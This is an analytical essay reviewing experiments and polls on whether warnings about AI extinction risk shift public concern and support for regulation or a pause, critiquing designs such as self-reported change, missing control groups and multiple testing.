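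Across all four texts, 79% of participants reported more concern and 80% more support for regulation. The answer options made high figures likely. Three of the five options for concern were degrees of "more concerned" (the others were "less concerned" and "no change"), so someone who picked at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time.

Wilson's evidence that short readings can change people's level of concern consists only of participants' own reports that they had changed. He calls the finding definitive and cites an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate effect. But f measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and it is calculated from the same test in which he found no statistically significant difference between them. If all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount, f would have been zero.

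Political scientists have studied how reliable such reports are. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) think these voters mostly meant that they supported him anyway. Their term for this is response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one asked because they want to express something else.

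In their notation, Y(1) is a person's attitude given some information and Y(0) is what it would have been without it. The effect of the information on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

To say how much something changed their opinion, people have to work out their present opinion, imagine the opinion they would otherwise have had, and compare the two. Many just report their present opinion. Graham and Coppock tested this by letting a random part of their sample state their opinion first. Those people exaggerated the change substantially less.

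The same thing could easily have happened in Wilson's pilot. Someone who had wanted strict AI laws for years could only say so by ticking "much more supportive of regulating AI". Such answers would inflate the 80% even if those respondents had learned nothing from the text.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion and then for the opinion they think they would have had without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared this method with asking directly about change, using questions about a new COVID variant. When asked directly, 39% said they were more concerned, but Graham and Coppock's method found increased concern in only 17%. People may still guess wrongly about what they would have thought. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* lists four corrections to the paper, but none affects the evidence that asking directly about change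 gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than their method does.

Asking people for their views before and after avoids most of this guesswork. Their first answer is on record, so they don't have to remember or imagine it, and those who already supported regulation can say so at the start. Changes measured this way also tend to be smaller. After an hour-long session on AI extinction at Harvard, a third of the audience gave a higher estimate of the risk, whereas nearly four-fifths of Wilson's readers reported more concern after reading for about three minutes. The questions and audiences were different, but it seems unlikely that three minutes of reading was more than twice as persuasive as the hour at Harvard.

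### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study, so they were measuring the effect of their own event.

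They did try to make the conversation two-sided. Kestin collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and put them to Soares. One was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. So the audience heard some reasons to doubt the warning, which most of the Observatory's participants probably did not.

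The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, which exaggerates the change because people chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The results varied with how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

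| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such an event is most likely to change the views of newcomers. That is plausible, and it would matter a lot to campaigners, because most of the public is closer to the top row than to the bottom one. But the 60% is nine people out of 15, and newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll.

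The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, so the talk itself may have affected the answers. Someone who found it surprising might decide they had known very little, while someone who found nothing new in it might feel like an expert. This could produce part of the pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking before the talk would have avoided this problem.

Only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, and the authors call the evidence for a downward trend weak. They suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the point about language models. Alternatively, the experts may have heard the arguments before, which would explain why the other eight did not change their estimates.

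The results leave out many attendees. Of about 180 people, 129 answered before the event and 113 afterwards, but only 89 did both. If the 40 people who answered only beforehand had not changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

The study had no question about restrictions, but participants had to estimate the risk on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A higher estimate therefore reflects a more pessimistic view of a world without restrictions. People with that view have a reason to want restrictions, but they may also think that restrictions would fail or that another country would ignore them.

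### How much of the change is real?

Asking people for their views both before and after they see the material could make effects look smaller than they are, because people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found little or no such distortion across six studies, and a large gain in precision. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw), which tested 13,163 US adults, found that asking beforehand consistently shrank the effects, but only by a small amount on average.

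Those results support asking the same question twice in an experiment, where the control group also answers twice. The Observatory and the Harvard researchers had no control group, so repeating the question may explain part of their results.

Demand effects are the more common worry, but studies have found little evidence of them in online surveys. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers were testing or expected to find. On average, this did not change the results. Even paying people to give the expected answer made a difference only some of the time. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), also concludes that the problem appears limited and that good design can normally deal with it.

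This is more reassuring about the Observatory's results than about the Harvard study's. Mummolo and Peterson told participants the purpose of their research, and the participants mostly did not change their answers to help. The Observatory's participants may not have done so either, even though the Observatory did nothing to hide its purpose and asked them the same questions before and after an article about AI killing everyone. The Observatory's figures also suggest that its participants were not especially eager to please. Adding "AI" to a list would have been an easy way to satisfy the researcher, but in the first study most people neither added it nor moved it up.

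Demand effects may be stronger in a lecture hall than in an online survey. Mummolo and Peterson note that in laboratory studies these effects come mainly from cues that researchers give in person, which an online form removes. The Harvard audience had just spent an hour with Kestin and Soares. Anonymous polling reduces embarrassment in front of others, but does less about a private wish to be agreeable. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign that beliefs really changed. But someone who wanted to show that the talk had worked could also report more confidence.

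Another explanation for the absence of demand effects is that participants in survey experiments pay too little attention to act on the researcher's wishes. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes this argument to a researcher named Sood. If he is right, many of the Observatory's participants may have skimmed the articles too, and the effect on someone who read them properly could be larger.

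Peter Wildeford, commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's posts, warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. He advised weighting the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. He also asked whether 300 people were enough. The Observatory replied that a small sample can detect a large change, but agreed that bigger studies would be valuable.

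The reply is right about the average rise in support for a pause, but it is weaker on comparisons between outlets, which rest on groups of 50. It also doesn't answer the point about politics. Suppose support for a government moratorium rose by 15 points among Biden voters and by 5 among Trump voters. A sample with 74% Biden voters would show a rise of about 12 points, while an evenly divided public would show 10. Weighting the sample to match the public would lower the estimate without changing the conclusion. Weighting would matter much more if support had fallen among Trump voters, which is possible when the warning comes from an outlet they distrust.

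The Observatory could easily have added a control group. If support for a government moratorium had risen by 3 points in that group, the warnings would account for about 10 points of the 13-point rise.

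## What do experiments with a control group find?

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with control groups and 10,800 participants in total. People who read headlines about existential threats from AI rated AI as more capable of causing such threats, but the published results don't cover restrictions. A smaller experiment, for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, measured support for a six-month AI pause. A frightening article raised support more than a hopeful one did.

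### Five headlines

The control group read nothing. Every other participant read five headlines with the short texts that introduce the articles. Some read only about existential risks, some only about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and some only about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

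The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3). All came from Prolific, and nobody took part twice. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 750 people in the first two studies and 1,200 in the last.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes, which the researchers call AI's perceived capability. The extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. A quarter-point rise is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step and nobody else changing. Published results for a similar question suggest that answers on this scale had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations, which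 is small but respectable for five headlines.

The question is ambiguous, though. Someone might give a higher rating because they now think AI could kill everyone in principle, while still thinking that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after Study 1, so from Study 2 on they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. But the article's regression results don't include the effect of the extinction headlines on the perceived likelihood of existential harm. The best-supported finding is therefore about what people think AI could do, and someone can believe the danger is possible without thinking it likely enough to justify a pause.

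### Why 69 hypotheses weaken some of the results

The researchers preregistered all three studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This stops researchers from searching the data for a striking result and then claiming to have expected it. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some results can appear statistically significant by chance.

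A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If none of the headlines had any effect, about 3 or 4 of 69 tests would be statistically significant by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). If the tests were also independent, there would be a 97% chance of at least one significant result.

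A correction for multiple tests raises each p-value. The simplest method multiplies it by the number of tests, so with the 24 hypotheses of Study 3, a p-value of 0.04 would become 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi used a milder correction, which raised the 0.04 to 0.25. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Corrected p-value |
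|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
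| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Seven of these ten results are significant before the correction and only three afterwards. A result that fails the corrected test may still be real. The rise of 0.31 points, for example, is in the same direction as two much firmer results on the same outcome, so it would be odd to dismiss it as chance. But the headlines moved answers only slightly, by about 6% of the distance from the lowest to the highest rating on the five-point scale and about 3% on the ten-point scale.

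### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. If many people support restrictions on AI because of jobs or misinformation, a warning that made those problems seem trivial could lose a campaign as much support as it gained.

Only one result suggests that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms: in Study 2, the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points. Study 3, which had more people per group, found a small rise, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 that rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Study 1 also found that extinction headlines made AI seem *more* capable of immediate harm. The researchers conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, and the results support that conclusion.

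The control group in Study 1 read nothing, so the rise may come partly from reading alarming news about AI and partly from learning about extinction in particular. If the headlines made people generally uneasy about AI, they might rate every danger a little higher. Comparing the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms would help to separate the two effects.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps they didn't take the existential statements literally, or perhaps people don't rate harms in proportion to their severity on a ten-point scale. The greater concern about immediate harms is one reason some campaigners prefer to talk about them. *From Catastrophic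 to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) favors this approach after testing messages on 1,063 people.

Distraction could also happen in institutions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, the Zurich result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a regulator with 20 staff has to choose what they work on, and surveys of the public can't show how it would choose.

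### The policy questions Hoes and Gilardi asked

The three studies measured 19 outcomes, and several come closer to measuring support for restrictions than anything in the table. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development, and recorded whether they signed one. In Study 2 they added questions about support for AI governance and policies. They dropped all of these from Study 3, the largest, to focus on capability, likelihood and impact.

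The article does not report how the headlines affected the petition or the policy questions. There may still have been an effect, since the article is short and deals only with the distraction hypothesis. The researchers have put their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone can check whether the extinction headlines raised support for AI policies.

Even if the answer were clear, signing the petition would be weak evidence of support for a pause, because an AI company could also endorse "responsible AI development." The groups in Study 2 may also have been too small. With about 750 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference on a yes-or-no question, but it would often miss a smaller one.

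The difference could be much smaller, judging by the climate experiment in 27 countries. Its effect on support for public action was about a fifth of its effect on the belief that humans cause climate change. If extinction headlines worked the same way, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on beliefs would mean an effect of 0.04 on policy views, and an experiment would need about 9,800 people in each group to detect it reliably. We should then expect a null result in Study 2 whether or not the headlines had a small effect on policy views.

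### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

The Oxford experiment gives some reason to think that the effect on policy shrinks less. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Each article explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The first described only the risks, the second was more hopeful and emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

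The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% gave the risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. With about 300 people per group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 11 points. The share of the frightening article's readers who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. So the article persuaded some people who would otherwise have dismissed the risk, and also alarmed people who were already worried.

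Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so an AI agency with the same powers could impose binding restrictions, although some participants may have pictured something milder. Support was significantly higher in all three briefed groups than in the control group. With groups of this size, a difference must be about 0.16 standard deviations to be significant, so the measured increases were probably at least that large, far larger than the effect of the climate message.

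Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three articles did not differ significantly on this question. The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. That question included a short overview of opinions on the pause, so participants had seen more than a one-sided article before they answered.

The hopeful article did as well as the fearful one at building support for an agency, but worse for a pause. To find out why, the researcher asked participants what they had felt while reading and how effective they thought regulation would be. She then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an article's effect comes through an intermediate factor such as fear. People who felt more fear were more supportive of both measures. But readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work and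 found the article more credible, which seems to have made up for the fear it didn't produce.

That makes sense if people see an agency as a solution. Someone who is only mildly worried about AI may think a new agency is a good idea after reading that safety measures are promising, while someone who is terrified but thinks officials could never control AI has little reason to want one. A pause, by contrast, is a way to buy time when nobody has a solution. Feelings of hope went with *lower* support for a pause, presumably because people who think the problem is under control see less need to stop. If so, people campaigning for a pause should use a different briefing from people campaigning for a regulator.

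The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the articles had an effect. The researcher randomised only the articles, so if people who frighten easily tend to support a pause anyway, the analysis overstates the effect of fear. She also used only one article of each kind. She wrote all three to be comparable, but accepts that they differed in more than emotion. An experiment with several frightening and several hopeful articles would show whether the pattern holds.

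Multiple testing is a problem here too. The experiment had at least ten outcomes, and four groups can be compared in six ways, which makes at least 60 comparisons. If the articles did nothing, about three in 60 would still be significant by chance. The researcher says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. Chance probably doesn't explain the effect on perceived risk, because every measure of existential risk showed the same pattern, but the results on regulation and the pause each come from a single question.

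Republicans saw more risk from AI than other participants did but were less supportive of regulating it. If they object to federal agencies, a briefing that raised their estimate of the risk further might do little to raise their support for a bill. The experiment did not test whether assurances that regulation would work persuade Republicans more than fear does.

### A longer warning in 2026

Both of those experiments are a few years old, and people have heard much more about AI since, but a newer one shows that a text can still change their views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to read one of five packets of articles. Four were neutral explanations of AI systems. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", had excerpts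 from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society.

The researchers were mainly interested in anthropomorphic language, which describes AI in human terms, as in "how they think". Rewriting the neutral packets to contain more or less of it made little or no difference to readers' views of AI. The researchers included the Doomsday packet to check that a single session of reading could change anyone's mind. Its 97 readers shifted their views substantially and also began to describe AI in more human terms.

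The content of a warning probably matters more than its style. Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language about AI had at most a small immediate effect by itself, while an explicit warning had a large one. This eases the worry that the warnings in the other experiments worked mainly by making AI sound like a creature with a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that such language may make speculative dangers more vivid, but calls for more research.

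The researchers also made sure that participants did the reading, by requiring them to answer at least 7 of 9 comprehension questions correctly. Participants earned $16.50 and took 38 minutes on average. The results therefore describe people who read the material properly, which campaigners can't count on the public to do. The rule removed 3 of the 100 people assigned to the Doomsday packet and 82 of the 800 assigned to the others. This difference makes the groups slightly less comparable than if everyone assigned had been kept, though probably not enough to explain a substantial shift.

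The survey covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. It did not ask about regulation or a pause. To avoid repetition, it used different questions about losing control before and after the reading. If the second set was easier to agree with, concern would appear to rise in every group, so the useful comparison is with the change among the 718 people who read neutral packets.

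Trust in safety testing could affect which restrictions people support. Someone who fears AI but trusts the tests might want a law requiring them, while someone who has lost faith in the tests may see a pause as the only safe option. Asking about support for both required testing and a pause would show whether a warning moves people from one to the other.

### Experiments with a few dozen people

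Two other experiments tested whether a thought exercise could increase support for international cooperation on advanced AI. In one, 39 Americans considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded they would trust nobody. In the other, 40 Americans imagined being president when China made a breakthrough in AI, and decided whether to order a military strike. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

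We can learn very little from these results about whether briefings work. The statement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI averaged above 6 on a seven-point scale, so agreement could rise by less than a point. Preference for a joint international project over a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. With about 20 people in each group, a difference would also have to exceed 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is three times the effect of the Zurich headlines on beliefs. An experiment would have more room to find an effect among people such as Harvard undergraduates, of whom only about 40% agreed with the CAIS statement in a 2024 survey cited by Kestin and Soares.

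The high scores may not reflect views about AI in particular either. One reader of the results objected that people would probably oppose one country having sole control over almost anything. An international project is also not a restriction, since governments could cooperate to build superintelligence faster.

Conservatives and liberals had similar attitudes to cooperation, but in the war scenario 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. Support for cooperation can therefore be a poor guide to what people decide under pressure. The study had only 40 participants, so the percentages are very imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

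An earlier pilot used much the same scenario with 42 people from a Telegram channel, most of them probably well informed about AI. About half read the scenario first. Everyone then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China within the next 100 years. Those who had read it gave higher estimates for all four:

- an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons (48%, compared with 39% in the control group)
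- mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres (28% and 23%)
- a robust pause in AI development by both countries (19% and 13%)
- moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project (20% and 13%)

A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, which is too low if the test treated the four estimates as independent, because an optimistic person is likely to give high numbers for all four.

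Even if the effect is real, it is an effect on what people expect, not on what they support. Someone who reads about a looming war might expect the two governments to be frightened into a deal but still oppose one. The 6-point rise in the estimated probability of a pause is therefore not evidence that briefings raise support for one.

### What experts did with an essay

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested warnings on AI experts, who can judge the arguments for themselves. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published research on it, and 111 replied. He randomly assigned them one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI that didn't mention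 extinction or human-level AI.

Giving the control group a *Wired* article is better in one respect than giving them nothing to read. Its readers also spent a few minutes thinking about AI and answered the same questions twice, so any extra change among the other participants would be due to the warnings. But the experts reacted similarly to Aschenbrenner's dramatic essay and to the *Wired* article, so the slight rise in their concern may have had nothing to do with extinction.

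Before the reading, 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the weak result. Field thinks experts have coherent worldviews that a short text won't shift. He groups them into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. One participant complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

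The small sample is an equally good explanation. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. An effect of the size that Hoes and Gilardi found would be very hard to detect in groups that small, so we can't conclude that experts are harder to persuade than the public.

Experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and Field suggests that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, giving them the arguments should have raised their concern, but it hardly did. One excerpt may be too little, or worry may lead experts to read about AI safety rather than the reverse. None of the nine statements the experts rated was about restrictions, although one was about whether safety work slows progress.

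### Trials that randomise something else

Some recent experiments on AI policy use random assignment but don't test whether telling people about extinction risk raises support for binding restrictions. The largest, reported in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 participants in seven countries. In December 2025, participants saw pairs of imaginary regulations and said which they preferred. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

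People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose regulations that put safety first than those that put innovation first. This shows that a regulation's content affects its popularity. The experiment can't show what a warning does, because everyone read the same kind of balanced introduction to AI's risks and benefits. People who considered AI risky preferred safety more strongly, but this correlation doesn't show that their view of the risk caused the preference.

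Other trials randomise information, but about different subjects. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment at Cornell University with 1,500 participants, planned for June 2026. A third would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, a third would watch one on how it can make workers more productive, and the control group would watch one about an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include an index of support for regulating AI. The registration contains no results and no mention of extinction.

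The Cornell trial could still provide a useful benchmark. If a video about jobs raises support for AI regulation by, say, 0.15 standard deviations, an extinction video would have to raise it by more to justify using a stranger message. The control group also watches a video, so simply having watched one won't explain a difference between the groups.

Finally, some experiments randomise the form of a warning but give one to every participant, so they have no control group. For *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, and rose more when the story had an identifiable victim instead of statistics. The difference between the stories is good evidence about how to write one, but the rise after every story has the same weaknesses as any other before-and-after result.

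### The randomised effects side by side

The effects in this table are differences from people who did not get the briefing, except where noted in the last column. Only the Oxford experiment has a result on whether people support a pause, rather than whether they predict one.

| Study | People | Briefing | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Studies 1 and 3 | 7,800 in four groups | Five extinction headlines | AI's capability of existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 and +0.25 |
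| Hoes and Gilardi, Studies 2 and 3 | 7,800 in four groups | Five extinction headlines | Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | −0.42 and +0.11, neither significant after correction |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 in four groups | Frightening article | Share giving the highest risk rating | 9%, compared with 2% |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 in four groups | Frightening, hopeful or mixed article | Support for a federal AI agency | Higher after all three |
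| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 in four groups | Frightening, hopeful or mixed article | Support for a six-month pause | Largest rise after the frightening article |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 readers of the warning, 718 of neutral texts | Articles on catastrophic risks | Views on control, jobs, testing and AI's overall effect | Substantial shift from before to after |
| Two cooperation experiments | 39 and 40 | Trust exercise; war scenario | Support for international cooperation | No significant change |
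| Telegram pilot | 42 | War scenario | Estimated probability of a US–China pause | 19%, compared with 13% |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 87 experts in four groups | One of three warnings | Agreement with nine statements on AI risk | No significant change |
| Bottan and Preuss | 1,500 planned | Videos on technology and jobs | Support for regulating AI | No results posted |

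## Does it matter who gives the warning?

A warning can persuade people through its argument or through the reputation of the person who gives it. Each item in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies had its own speaker and its own text, so we can't separate the two effects in those results. A study that could separate them would give everyone the same words and vary only the source. One experiment did this and found that the source hardly mattered, but its message was about AI and electricity use, not extinction. There is no known randomised test of an extinction warning from the head of an AI company, although such warnings were widely reported in September 2026.

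### Expertise and self-interest

Most people can't check an argument about superintelligence for themselves, so they judge it partly by whether the speaker is likely to know. AI company leaders have this kind of credibility because they see models that nobody outside their companies has used. They also have a product to sell, which could make their warnings either more or less convincing.

People tend to believe statements that harm the speaker, because the speaker has no obvious reason to invent them. A chief executive who warns customers that his product might kill them may therefore be sincere. But the same warning can work as advertising. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), portraying AI as immensely powerful and even dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising even though it scares consumers.

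Bayes' rule shows how much depends on which reading a listener prefers:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%, and both think company leaders would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real. One thinks leaders would give a false alarm 20% of the time, because it would hurt their business. After hearing a warning, her odds become (10/90) × (80/20) ≈ 0.44, a probability of 31%. The other thinks leaders would give a false alarm 60% of the time, because it attracts investors. His odds become (10/90) × (80/60) ≈ 0.15, a probability of 13%. People don't do this calculation in their heads, but it shows how the same warning can alarm one person much more than another.

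### How Americans received the CAIS statement

Both independent scientists and company heads signed the CAIS statement. On June 2 and 3, 2023, three days after its publication, Rethink Priorities showed it to US adults on Prolific and weighted 2,407 responses to match the population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. Everyone saw the same sentence, so the poll can't show whether the signatories' reputations made any difference.

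Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of Americans would have answered exactly zero. Rethink Priorities itself expects such answers to depend heavily on the wording of the question and the response options. In an earlier survey that offered verbal options, 66% chose "not at all likely", which is hard to reconcile with a median of 15%.

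The statement doesn't seem to have made people much more anxious in its first few days. Rethink Priorities asked people in mid-April, and again in June, how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. But many people may not have heard of the statement by then, and the question wasn't about extinction.

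Rethink Priorities warns that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would make AI risk a comparable priority to pandemics or nuclear weapons. Someone could also reject the comparison with nuclear war and still want strict rules. So the share who would back a binding restriction could be higher or lower than 59%. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues saw "little strong evidence" that warnings from authority figures, including this statement, had increased public interest in regulating AI. They were arguing for a different kind of message, and they wrote before the events of 2026.

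### Why some people disagreed

In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed this time, and Rethink Priorities sorted their comments by theme. A comment could fit several themes or none.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
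| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The last row represents two people, so a little over 300 people disagreed and the 36% could be off by about 5 points.

None of these themes is about the signatories' motives. If many Americans had dismissed the statement in 2023 as a sales pitch, some of them would probably have written that. But they may not have known who had signed it, and people often can't say what made them doubt a claim.

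Much of the disagreement was about how AI compares with other threats. Respondents objected that AI was nowhere near as serious as nuclear war or pandemics, or that climate change would kill us first. Among people younger than the median age, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. One respondent rejected the word "extinction" but thought AI needed careful monitoring, so it would be a mistake to count that person as an opponent of restrictions.

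Expertise should help most with objections an expert could answer, such as that AI only does what people program it to do, or that someone can always switch it off. A famous AI scientist is less useful against the view that climate change is more urgent, because that is a judgement about priorities, on which the scientist has no special authority.

### Telling people that experts agree

Climate campaigners use expertise more directly, by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree. In the "gateway belief" model of van der Linden and colleagues, the effect of such a message on support for policy is a product of three steps:

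effect on support = a × b × c

Here *a* is the change in perceived agreement caused by the message, *b* is the change in belief per unit of perceived agreement, and *c* is the change in support per unit of belief. In the 27-country experiment by Većkalov and colleagues, perceived agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations (*a*), and belief that humans cause climate change rose by 0.10. If the message worked only through perceived agreement, *b* was about 0.2 (0.10 divided by 0.47). Even with a generous 0.5 for *c*, support would rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 2 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly.

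The main criticism of the model is that *b* and *c* rest on correlations, since experimenters randomise only the message. The direct comparison in the 27-country experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because its interval for the effect on support, from −0.03 to 0.08, includes both zero and the 0.05 that the model would predict. The dispute matters less to campaigners than it seems to, because the effect on policy views is small either way.

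### AI researchers don't agree

The climate message can work because nearly all climate scientists agree and many people don't realise it. AI has no comparable figure. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one extinction question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%.

An accurate message could even backfire. The median American in the Rethink Priorities poll put the chance of extinction at 15%, three times the researchers' median, even though the researchers' question also covered severe and permanent disempowerment. Hearing that "the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%" would probably reassure many people, though it might make someone who had answered 1% more worried. Campaigners could also say that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more, which is equally true and sounds much worse. But if the result depends on the phrasing, they are no longer just reporting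 what experts think.

Some researchers also object to using such surveys as evidence of expertise at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in a survey of this kind. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. Another researcher, Thomas Dietterich, thought almost any result on some of the questions could support an alarming conclusion. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting what those systems will do to humanity.

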